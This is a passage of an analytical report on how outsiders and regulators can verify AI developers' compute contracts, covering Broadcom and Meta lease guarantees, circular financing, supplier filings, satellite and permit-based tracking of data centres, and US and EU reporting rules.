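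1. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company.
2. The company buys chips and networking equipment from Broadcom.
3. It leases the equipment to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027.
4. If Anthropic does not meet its lease obligations, Broadcom covers any gap between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding balance.

Suppose that Anthropic defaults when the new company still owes $60 billion. Broadcom's promise then covers the first $43.5 billion, close to the maximum of about $43 billion that UA.News reports. Leaving aside anything the lenders recover from Anthropic, the losses fall as follows:

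| Equipment sells for | Broadcom pays | Financiers lose |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | nothing | $10 billion |
| $30 billion | $13.5 billion | $16.5 billion |
| $10 billion | $33.5 billion | $16.5 billion |

The financiers bear the first part of the loss, up to 27.5% of the balance, and Broadcom bears the rest. An analyst at the rating agency KBRA noted that TPUs are harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's chips, because fewer customers can use them. A low sale price is therefore quite likely if Anthropic fails. The financiers' share of the loss may fall on bond investors instead, because the banks plan to sell the debt on the bond markets in 2027, according to The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO’s Big Winner*.

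Broadcom also agreed in March 2026 to lend Anthropic money for some of its lease payments. Anthropic can borrow by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. This would cover about a third of a $125.2 billion lease commitment. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes at 85% of the market price.

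If Anthropic defaulted after borrowing $20 billion this way, Broadcom could lose that money and also have to pay the lenders. It would also lose the customer it expects to be its largest for computing chips in 2027. Broadcom's accounts would report the loan, the guarantee and the expected sales separately, so a verifier would have to combine them to see Broadcom's total exposure to Anthropic.

Anthropic can't count on the loan in a crisis. Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* reports that certain defaults could make much of the rent due immediately and limit Anthropic's use of the notes to pay it. An analyst who subtracted $42 billion from the rent Anthropic must pay in cash would therefore underestimate how much cash it could need after such a default.

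An earlier vehicle was harder to trace because its details were spread across four other companies' filings. Cape Fear Advisors combined them in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* and found that the vehicle had about $35 billion of debt, $29 billion of it guaranteed by Broadcom. Forkast puts Anthropic's chip-lease debt at $71 billion and separately mentions a preliminary follow-on deal of $36 billion. The $71 billion probably already includes the follow-on, since $35 billion and $36 billion add up to $71 billion, so adding another $36 billion would count the deal twice.

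### Meta's Hyperion data centre

The Hyperion deal uses the same tools, but the tenant, Meta, gives the guarantee. When Meta announced the venture in October 2025, funds managed by Blue Owl took 80% of it and Meta kept 20%. A Blue Owl vehicle called Beignet Investor raised most of the money by selling about $27 billion of bonds privately to large investors.

Meta pays rent to the venture, which passes money to Beignet, which pays the bondholders. The bonds run until 2049, so bondholders rely on Meta either repeatedly renewing its short lease or paying under its guarantee.

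Suppose Meta leaves when the guaranteed value is $28 billion and the campus is worth $18 billion. If the guarantee's conditions are met and its cap allows it, Meta owes the venture $10 billion. If the guarantee doesn't cover the full loss, Blue Owl's investors and Meta, through its 20% stake, absorb the rest before the bondholders do.

The guarantee protects investors if Meta no longer wants the building, but not if Meta runs out of money, because Meta owes both the rent and the guarantee. By contrast, Broadcom could still keep its promise if Anthropic failed. Meta is much stronger than most tenants, though, so it is unlikely to fail.

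No single set of accounts shows the whole chain. Meta's footnotes cover the lease and the guarantee, but Beignet owes the debt, and the bond terms are in documents meant for buyers. An insurer that bought the bonds lists them among its investments, where they may look like any other corporate bond. To work out what it would cost if Meta left, a verifier would need all three documents: the lease, the guarantee and the bond terms.

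### Nvidia's guarantees and an AMD supply contract

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, also supports its customers' borrowing. In 2025 it promised that until April 2032 it would buy computing capacity that the cloud company CoreWeave could not sell to others, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. CoreWeave disclosed the promise in an SEC filing. In August 2026 Nvidia signed a much larger guarantee, capped at $105 billion.

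When a chipmaker guarantees the value of its own chips, its ability to pay depends on why their value falls. Suppose Nvidia guarantees that a customer's chips will be worth $6 billion in three years, and they turn out to be worth $4 billion. If they lost value because Nvidia released a much better chip, it can probably cover the $2 billion from its new sales. But if demand for AI computing collapsed, Nvidia must pay the $2 billion while its own revenue is falling and all its other guarantees are also coming due. A lender that treats Nvidia's promise as independent of the chip market is therefore underestimating its risk.

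Anthropic's supply contract with AMD shows why a binding contract may still be impossible to value reliably. Anthropic can cancel only if AMD seriously breaches the contract, but it has not committed to pay a fixed sum. The cost should exceed $20 billion if Anthropic takes all the initial capacity, which is due to start arriving in 2027. AMD has also agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares. In reply to a confirmation letter, AMD could confirm that the contract exists and what it covers, but not how much Anthropic will end up paying.

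### Seeing an unlisted company through its suppliers

Before Anthropic filed, outsiders had to look for its contracts in other companies' documents. The most informative was SpaceX's prospectus, published when it went public in 2026. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, the prospectus showed that Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity under a contract that ran until May 2029 and was worth more than $40 billion. Cape Fear Advisors also found the 90-day cancellation clause in the prospectus. The data-centre operator TeraWulf reported a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky.

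The SpaceX figure was out of date within months, as the two companies signed further agreements between May and October that raised the maximum to $120.5 billion. An outsider relying on SpaceX's prospectus would have known the original contract's customer, price and exit terms, but only about a third of the eventual maximum.

Other suppliers disclosed less. In September 2025 Broadcom announced a $10 billion order from a customer it did not name. Many people guessed that it was OpenAI, which Broadcom denied. ZDNet Korea's *브로드컴, 100억 달러 규모 미스터리 고객 정체는 '앤트로픽'* (2025) reports that in December Broadcom's chief executive identified the customer as Anthropic and said it had ordered another $11 billion. Until then, anyone who attributed the first order to OpenAI would have overstated OpenAI's commitments and understated Anthropic's.

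Amazon combined its Anthropic contract with other customers' contracts in the backlog it reports for its cloud business. Sean calculates that Anthropic's $110 billion minimum is about 19% of that backlog of roughly $578 billion, a share that can't be worked out from the backlog alone. CoreWeave announced a multi-year deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release, but Cape Fear Advisors did not find it in any of CoreWeave's SEC filings, so a search limited to those filings would have missed it.

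Meanwhile, Anthropic's commitments were growing far faster than a reader of the suppliers' accounts would have expected. Between the end of 2025 and June 2026, its minimum purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion to $265.6 billion, and its leases not yet commenced from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. Global Data Center Hub warns that the two measures overlap, so they can't simply be added.

#### OpenAI through Oracle and Cerebras

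OpenAI does not plan to go public before 2027, so its contracts are still visible mainly through its suppliers. In June 2025 Oracle told the SEC that it had signed a cloud contract worth more than $30 billion a year from its 2028 financial year, but did not name the customer. That September Oracle reported that its remaining performance obligations had risen from $138 billion to $455 billion in one quarter. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years.

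The Journal's number fits the $317 billion jump well, which is good evidence that a contract of about that size exists. But Oracle had signed other customers in the same quarter, and readers could not separate those contracts from OpenAI's using only the total. They also could not tell from the total what OpenAI would owe if Oracle delivered late, or if OpenAI wanted less capacity in 2029.

Cerebras, a much smaller chipmaker, had to tell investors more because so much of its business depended on OpenAI. Its 2026 prospectus named OpenAI as the buyer of 750 megawatts of computing capacity under a contract worth more than $20 billion. It also disclosed that OpenAI had lent Cerebras $1 billion and received warrants (rights to buy Cerebras shares at a set price). A verifier would learn more about this contract from Cerebras's disclosures than about the $300 billion contract from Oracle's.

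Suppliers' accounts are therefore most useful for finding contracts with small companies and for setting a lower limit on what a developer has promised. They are poor evidence of the total, because adding up every disclosed OpenAI contract doesn't show how many others it has with private landlords, foreign companies or suppliers so large that they don't name their customers.

### Letters of intent and options

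Companies often announce deals before they have contracts. A letter of intent records what two parties hope to agree on and usually does not oblige either to complete the deal. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Two months later, Nvidia warned in its quarterly report that the parties might never reach a final agreement. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a $30 billion investment from Nvidia instead.

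Counting the $100 billion as a commitment would have overstated Nvidia's obligation by at least $70 billion. Nvidia's accounts were more reliable than the announcement, because a company must be more careful when it tells the SEC it has a contract than when it announces an ambition.

An option binds only one side. If a supplier gives a developer the right to buy another $20 billion of capacity, the supplier may have to reserve land and power for it, but the developer owes nothing until it exercises the option. The supplier should leave the $20 billion out of its remaining performance obligations, although both companies may include it in their announcement. If the developer pays to keep the option open, it has a small, certain cost, and a much larger one if it exercises the option.

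A verifier can usually classify a headline figure by asking what the developer would owe if it wanted none of the capacity. Under the $110 billion Amazon contract, the developer would owe the full amount, provided that Amazon delivers. Under the SpaceX contract after March 2027, the developer would owe about three months' payments, and under a typical letter of intent it would owe nothing.

### Circular financing

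In circular financing, a supplier gives money to a customer that uses it to buy the supplier's products. Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of new shares in a developer, which then orders $10 billion of chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chipmaker has in effect exchanged chips for shares. It reports $10 billion of revenue and a $6 billion profit, but its cash has fallen by $4 billion.

The arrangement can make sense for both companies. A chipmaker that believes in a developer gets a stake in it at a discount, and the developer gets chips without borrowing. But the chipmaker's revenue from the deal looks like evidence of demand from an independent buyer. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and its customer.

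Anthropic's suppliers have invested large sums in it. When it went public, it offered shares in a separate $26 billion sale to business partners including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) and Mascarenhas and Lipschultz's *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. Nvidia was to buy $10 billion of the shares. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the sale had closed. The $26 billion equals 37% of what Anthropic must pay under its contracts in the year to September 2027.

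However, Anthropic does not simply pass its suppliers' money back to them. In the first nine months of 2026 it earned $33.2 billion in revenue and spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure. Some of that revenue comes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which resell Claude, but the people using the models are mostly other companies' customers. This circular flow of money matters more for the commitments due after 2027, which Anthropic cannot pay from its current revenue.

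#### What it does to a supplier's word

A confirmation is useful partly because a supplier would normally object if a customer understated what it owed. But a supplier that also owns shares in the customer, has lent it money and has guaranteed its debts may gain more from keeping other lenders confident than from correcting a misleading account.

The supplier's reply is still good evidence that a contract exists. A company such as Broadcom has its own auditors and lawyers, and would take a serious legal risk by confirming a false document. The reply is weaker evidence that the customer can pay. If Broadcom admitted that Anthropic might not pay its rent, Broadcom might have to record losses on its own notes and guarantee, and find it harder to finance its next sale.

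Tracing deals through company filings is also less reliable for side agreements. If a chipmaker privately lets a developer postpone half of a large order, neither has much reason to disclose it, because the developer keeps its lenders' confidence and the chipmaker can still show its shareholders the full order. As with Enron's prepays, the counterparty may know what a contract conceals and help anyway.

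Suppliers with money at stake are arguably more reliable sources. Broadcom presumably examined Anthropic's finances more closely than an ordinary supplier would before agreeing to cover up to $43 billion of losses. Its willingness to take that risk suggests that, when it signed, it believed Anthropic would pay. But that belief may since have changed, and Broadcom was also trying to win a sale. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, thinks Broadcom needs such arrangements to compete with Nvidia.

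Circular financing usually gives both parties more reason to exaggerate their commitments than to hide them, because a large order helps the chipmaker's share price and the developer's next fundraising. A verifier should therefore worry more about undisclosed exit rights than about undisclosed contracts between the two. Outsiders such as the landlord, the power company or a lender without a guarantee are best placed to help, because they lose money if the developer's commitment is weaker than it looked.

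## Physical traces of chips and data centres

A data centre leaves physical traces regardless of what its owner or tenants disclose. Carriers ship the chips, local officials approve the backup generators, and the finished campus can use as much power as a small city. A verifier can use this evidence to check whether a supplier has delivered what it promised and to look for unreported capacity. The evidence is much less useful for checking a contract that relies on a data centre that hasn't been built yet.

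### From the factory to the server rack

AI chips are easiest to count at the factory, because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. An authority with access to these companies could record nearly every new AI chip.

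Nvidia sells some chips directly to their users, but others pass through server builders, distributors and many small resellers, as Avellar and Grunewald describe in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). US exporters must file the details of each shipment electronically before it leaves. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, can read these filings, but the public cannot. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as weak on their own, because a determined buyer can forge papers or hide behind other companies.

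Customs statistics are easier to obtain but much less detailed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes research that used them to identify countries through which restricted chips probably travel. The main trade code covers all integrated circuits, so the statistics may show an unusual flow between two countries but not one company's order.

Records of individual transactions give more detail. They can expose a large buyer that publishes no accounts, but they don't show what it has agreed to buy next year. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the non-profit C4ADS examined records from 2022 to 2025 and linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to one Singapore company, Megaspeed International. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

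Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, bases its *AI Chip Owners* database mainly on chip sellers' revenue, analysts' estimates and press reports. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate from the database that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips can be traced to a named company. Another 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners as a group, and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

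Even a complete list of owners would leave out most AI developers, because the database lists rented chips under the cloud company. It also lists some chips under a technology company when outside investors own part of them through a special-purpose vehicle. Sellers record revenue when chips reach their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, so the chips might not start running until months after the sale is recorded.

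### Reading a site from outside

Permits are often the earliest detailed evidence of a new data centre. Backup generators usually run on diesel, so the developer normally needs an air quality permit. The application gives the number and size of the generators, and often the address, the owner and the number of buildings planned. Grid operators sometimes announce large new connections too. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

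Once work begins, satellites can follow it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes using free, low-resolution images to date the land clearing and the roofs, then buying sharper ones to look for cooling equipment, rows of generators and a substation. Together these distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of the computing inside:

1. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit and count the units and their fans.
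2. A model based on hundreds of commercial products estimates how much heat each unit can remove.
3. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the total gives their power use, after an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies.
4. Dividing that power by the amount each chip needs, including its share of the supporting equipment, gives the number of chips.

The last step depends heavily on which chips are inside. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), 100 megawatts (MW) would run about 69,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 48,000 of the newer GB200 chips, which together do the work of 121,000 H100s. A satellite image can't show which type is installed, so analysts usually infer it from what the owner was buying at the time.

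Chip type matters even more for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's power at 170 MW. If the site held GB200s, that would be enough for the equivalent of about 206,000 H100s. It probably uses Huawei chips, which lowers the estimate to 81,000.

Electricity use is another clue, but cryptocurrency mines draw power steadily, as AI training does. The US government has identified 137 of these mines, some as large as 500 MW. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other heavy computing for AI training.

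### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI has compared several of its estimates with other evidence. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power.

| What Epoch AI estimated | Main evidence | Estimate | Range | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling at a Google building in Omaha | Seven cooling towers with two fans each | 210.5 MW | Not given | About 212 MW, from a permit |
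| Power of one building at OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas | Six sources, including company reports, cooling and chips | 147 MW | 139 to 190 MW | The six sources are the comparison |
| OpenAI's computing at the end of 2025 | OpenAI's statement that it used 1.9 gigawatts (GW) | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 1.64 million, from reported spending |
| Anthropic's computing at the end of 2025 | An OpenAI memo putting Anthropic at 1.4 GW | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 0.47 to 0.67 million at two Amazon campuses |

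Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates for individual sites to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. This range may be optimistic for unfamiliar designs, because the group adjusted its cooling model to fit some of the same data it used to measure the errors. Epoch once put a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin at 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size, because it had mistaken one type of cooling for another.

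An error of this size can conceal a large contract. If a campus is estimated at 500 MW and the estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4, the true capacity could be anywhere from 357 to 700 MW. At Epoch AI's average cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, the 343 MW between those limits would cost about $13 billion. A verifier could confirm that a supplier had built roughly the promised 500 MW, but could not tell whether it had also set aside 50 MW for an undisclosed customer.

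The power-based estimate of OpenAI's compute can't test the company's disclosure, because it starts from that disclosure. An estimate based on spending is a better test. The two estimates agree closely for 2025, but for the end of 2024 the spending estimate was about 506,000 H100 equivalents and the power estimate only 384,000.

The Anthropic figure starts from a rival's memo, which is weak evidence, and its range comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Two Amazon campuses provide some independent support. The one in Indiana, widely reported to be for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100 equivalents, and the one in Mississippi, which probably also serves Anthropic, held about 200,000. Together they would account for 56% of the estimate. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't confirm or rule out the estimate because, as Tom's Hardware noted, it gives neither capacity in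 gigawatts nor a breakdown by chip type.

Outside estimates also cover only part of the world's capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of it, across 86 sites, in September 2026 and 46% by 3 December, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 15% is out of date. The rest isn't necessarily secret, since Epoch AI started with the largest sites and mostly with American ones.

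Outsiders can check few other estimates. The research firm SemiAnalysis has its own satellite-based model but sells it to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

### Methods designed for AI agreements

Researchers have also studied how countries could check each other's compliance with limits on AI development. These checks are meant to establish where the chips are and what they are computing, and a contract verifier needs some of the same information.

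Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in two. Inspectors must establish that declared computing is what its owner claims, and that there is no undeclared computing, either at known data centres or at hidden ones. They propose six layers of evidence, each of which could eventually verify compliance by itself:

- security features built into the chips
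- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Baker and colleagues think the last three layers could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that the other three could probably be evaded until researchers solve a long list of problems. They treat satellite images as a supplement to these layers.

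Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately if governments let them in, but that most of the technical methods need years of research. They would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across many small sites.

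Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and concluded that finding hidden sites would be the first method to fail as the amount of computing that matters gets smaller. In one test, software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed every smaller one. They acknowledge that the threshold rests on this single analysis, and that deliberate concealment could hide larger sites.

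This limit matters less for financial commitments. A 10 MW data centre costs roughly $380 million at Epoch AI's average, so a contract worth tens of billions will normally need sites large enough to see. Identifying whose contract a site serves is harder than finding the site.

The table draws mainly on the ratings by Ansari and by Avellar and Grunewald.

| Method | What it would establish | Readiness |
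|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit and check serial numbers | Location and quantity | In use, but costly |
| Satellite images and permits | Location and approximate quantity at large sites | In use |
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Quantity for each customer, and some signs of use | Records exist; independent audits are a proposal |
| Central register of chips | Location and ownership | Feasible soon |
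| Timing a chip's replies to known servers | Approximate location | Early use |
| Asking an owner to send in a randomly chosen chip | That the chip was probably in the right country | Proposal using existing technology |
| Devices that monitor data passing between chips | Use | Research |
| Meters built into chips | Amount of computing done | Research, then years to replace older chips |

The time a chip takes to reply to a server limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. A chip that replies within four thousandths of a second is at most 600 kilometres away. Nvidia's version, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 chips, and the company will require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI to install it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Those 100,000 chips are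 only about 0.5% of the 20.2 million in Koopmanschap and Barten's count. In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to put the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips, into the annual defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The act had not yet become law.

Methods for monitoring what chips compute will take longer to develop. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explores monitoring the link between a whole cluster and the internet, so that inspectors would not need a device on every server. Ansari cites an estimate that meters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

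Even the established methods can fail against a determined owner. Timing works only once a chip is installed and online, and someone who controls the network may be able to distort the result. An owner can also show inspectors fake equipment. In 2026 US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of using dummy servers to pass an inspection after sending the real ones to China.

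### Proof of delivery and proof of promise

All of these methods detect chips and buildings that already exist or are on their way. A forward commitment can exist long before either. Suppose a developer signs a 15-year lease in January 2026, at $1 billion a year, on a campus that is due to open in January 2029:

| Date | What happens | What an outsider could observe | Rent promised |
|---|---|---|---|
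| January 2026 | The developer signs the lease | Nothing | $15 billion |
| Early 2027 | The landlord applies for permits | The landlord's name and the planned generators | $15 billion |
| Mid-2027 | Builders clear the land | The size of the site | $15 billion |
| Late 2028 | Workers install cooling and chips | Approximate capacity | $15 billion |
| January 2029 | The campus opens | Heat and power use | $15 billion |

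The developer owes the same amount throughout, provided the landlord delivers, but there is nothing to photograph for the first year. Epoch AI adds a planned data centre to its database only after construction starts, so in practice the database covers only the next two or three years. IBTimes UK reported that Anthropic's commitments run to 2045. Some of the buildings behind those later payments may already be standing, but they would look the same whether the tenant had signed for four years or 20.

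A building also reveals little about who has rented it. At the Lake Mariner campus in New York State, TeraWulf is the developer, Fluidstack is its tenant, Anthropic rents from Fluidstack, and Google supports the lease, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Satellite images would not show any of these relationships. Tenants can change without any building work. In April 2026 a Malaysian landlord ended Megaspeed's contract and gave its 68.4 MW of capacity to another customer.

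Construction can stop while the contract continues, or the reverse. Satellite images showed that Microsoft had paused the second phase of its Wisconsin campus in January 2025. They could not show whether Microsoft had cancelled any orders for that phase, or what it would owe for cancelling them.

| Fact about the contract | Shipment records | Permits and grid notices | Satellite images and power use | Chip inspections and location checks |
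|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity already delivered | Partly | No | Yes, roughly | Yes |
| Location | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owner | The buyer, who may resell | Often, for the building | No | Only with a register |
| Tenant | No | Rarely | No | Rarely |
| Capacity promised for later | No | Partly, after an application | Partly, after work starts | No |
| Price | Only on invoices for chips already sold | No | No | No |
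| Length and exit rights | No | No | No | No |
| Who pays if the site stands idle | No | No | No | No |

Physical evidence is most useful when a payment depends on delivery, as in Anthropic's contract with Nscale, because an empty site would be a good reason to question a large bill. It can also be used to check when a lease began. If thermal images show that a campus has been running for six months while its tenant still reports that the lease has not commenced, the tenant's auditor should ask why. The explanation may be innocent. For example, the landlord may have handed over only one of eight buildings to that tenant.

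A verifier can also use buildings to search for unreported contracts without starting from a company's own list. An examiner could list every large campus in a region, ask each landlord who rents it, and compare the answers with the leases developers have reported. This could uncover an undisclosed lease on a finished building. It would miss leases on buildings that nobody has started. It would also miss many cloud contracts, because a cloud company can often supply the promised computing from any of its data centres.

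## Which financial methods would work for compute contracts

Satellite images and permits can show computing capacity that already exists, but a contract may be the only evidence of the capacity a developer will get in 2030. Financial supervisors would read such a contract to find debts, while officials who oversee AI development would read it to find computing power, so a record designed for one group may be nearly useless to the other.

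### Two purposes

A financial supervisor needs to know who owes how much, when each payment is due, and who loses money if it doesn't arrive. The Federal Reserve's November 2026 stability report found that the largest technology companies might absorb the losses from a downturn and so protect other companies. But it also found that the technology companies' exposure could be "substantially larger" than their balance sheets suggest, according to Schroeder.

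An official who oversees AI development needs to know who will have how much computing capacity, and when. Developers use it to train larger models and to run AI systems that help with their research. A government that wants to test a powerful model before anyone uses it would benefit from knowing a year ahead that a developer will have enough chips to train one.

The same contract can matter a great deal for one purpose and very little for the other, as Anthropic's deals show:

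| Contract | Debt a financial supervisor would count | Capacity an AI agency would count |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's take-or-pay contract | At least $110 billion | Everything Amazon delivers until 2036 |
| SpaceX's contract, after March 2027 | About $9.3 billion for three months' notice | Everything SpaceX delivers, costing up to $37 billion a year |
| Broadcom's guarantee on leased chips | Up to about $43 billion, owed by Broadcom | None beyond the chips Anthropic already leases |
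| AMD's supply contract | No fixed sum | The initial capacity, due to start arriving in 2027 |

A register that included only firm debts would leave out most of the SpaceX capacity, because Anthropic can cancel it. There would be no reason to include Broadcom's guarantee in a register of capacity.

### Converting money into capacity

Suppose a developer promises $10 billion for rented chips that will run continuously. The number of chips depends on the price and the period:

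chips = total payment / (price per chip-hour × hours of use)

Five years contain 43,800 hours, so at an illustrative price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the $10 billion pays for about 91,000 chips. At $5, it pays for half as many. If the data centre opens two years late and the developer spends the full $10 billion over the remaining three, the number of chips rises.

| Price per chip-hour | Chips over five years | Chips over three years |
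|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | 91,000 | 152,000 |
| $5 | 46,000 | 76,000 |

The type of chip matters as well. One of Nvidia's GB200 chips does the work of about 2.5 of its older H100s. If a GB200 costs $5 and an H100 costs $2.50, the contract for 46,000 GB200s would provide as much computing as about 115,000 H100s, which is more than the contract for 92,000 H100s would provide.

The dollar value of a real contract also leaves its computing capacity uncertain. Anthropic's $110 billion minimum commitment to Amazon would pay for about 500,000 chips over ten years at $2.50 per chip-hour, or 250,000 at $5. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't include the prices or chip types needed to narrow this range. An AI agency would therefore need to know the contracted capacity, by chip type and delivery date.

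### What authorities can see now

#### Contracts in lenders' files

Bank supervisors have the best existing access to the contracts. A bank that lends to a data-centre developer usually expects to be repaid from the tenant's rent, so it will want to see the lease and any guarantee of the lease. Examiners can read these documents in the bank's loan file, including the prices and exit rights that companies black out in public filings. The file may also give the site's power capacity and its delivery dates, which matter to the bank because a late building may earn no rent.

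Supervisors could also ask every large bank for the loans that depend on one developer's rent and add them up, which nobody did for Archegos's swaps. Mint puts the largest US banks' exposure at close to $1 trillion, which makes this worth doing, although that figure includes loans to technology companies and utilities that may not depend on any particular compute contract. On 13 November the OCC warned banks about opaque funding arrangements and fast-depreciating hardware, as Hill reported in *OCC Flags Credit Risks For Banks In AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026).

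But much of the borrowing takes place outside banks. *Rủi ro AI đứng đầu khảo sát ổn định tài chính* (Báo Mới, 2026) reports that by October 2026 companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing that year, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. More than $1.1 trillion was outstanding in public markets, and the full amount may be larger because private lending is hard to measure. In a speech quoted in Richter's *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Barr said that weaker companies were turning to more complex loans secured on their assets.

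Bank examiners see those deals only if a bank has lent to the vehicle or fund involved. If a developer pays from its own cash, there is no loan file. Gomes (2026), in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom*, argues that the Federal Reserve needs better data on private markets and on who would ultimately bear the losses. Examination files are also confidential, so an AI agency would need legal permission to use them.

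#### The US chip rule of November 2026

In 2023 BIS, the US export-control agency, tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through third countries. The companies could apparently still rent time on the chips in places such as Malaysia, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. BIS now says the 2023 rule covered such rentals all along.

A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to some foreign data centres. It applies if the exporter knows the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

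The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power. This equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA. At $2.50 an hour each, 750 chips cost about $16 million a year, so a limit set in computing power can cover contracts far too small to interest a financial supervisor. BIS also adds up the computing power of linked data centres, which makes it harder to avoid the limit by splitting an order.

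BIS expects exporters to keep records of how the data centre checked its customers and their owners, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes the exporter knows of a violation. The licence requirement also applies to operators that had no part in importing the chips, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

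An operator can hardly know how much computing it will provide without checking its contracts, so the rule probably makes operators review them. But the law firms' summaries mention no requirement to file contracts with BIS or to report their price or length. The licensing test also concerns customers from restricted countries, so BIS will learn little from it about how much capacity American developers have ordered.

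The rule's monthly reports come closer. They cover American companies, but only for chips already shipped to five countries. Suppliers can ship chips without a licence to US-headquartered companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil if they report each month. Each report must list the parties, their ultimate parents, any other end users, the product, the quantity, the computing power and the date. The United Arab Emirates has a separate licence requirement, with an exception for approved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

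#### Training records and two earlier proposals

The EU's AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models document the computing they used for training and share this with the EU's AI Office on request. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will exceed 10^25 computing operations, which can give regulators some warning of a large training run. But the documents describe the computing behind one model, not the contracts that supply it, and a developer can order far more capacity than one model needs.

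In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could be put to dangerous uses. In September it proposed that US companies report quarterly if they had, or planned to acquire within six months, a computing cluster above 10^20 operations per second. That is roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the precision of the calculations.

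The department had not finalized either proposal by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that called for cluster reporting. The November 2026 rule brings back some customer checks, mainly through chip exporters. The cluster proposal would have done more to record future capacity, but it covered only the next six months, while Anthropic's commitments run to 2045.

#### Evaluators inside laboratories

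On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined possible US legislation with five main elements. One would place independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Another was a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

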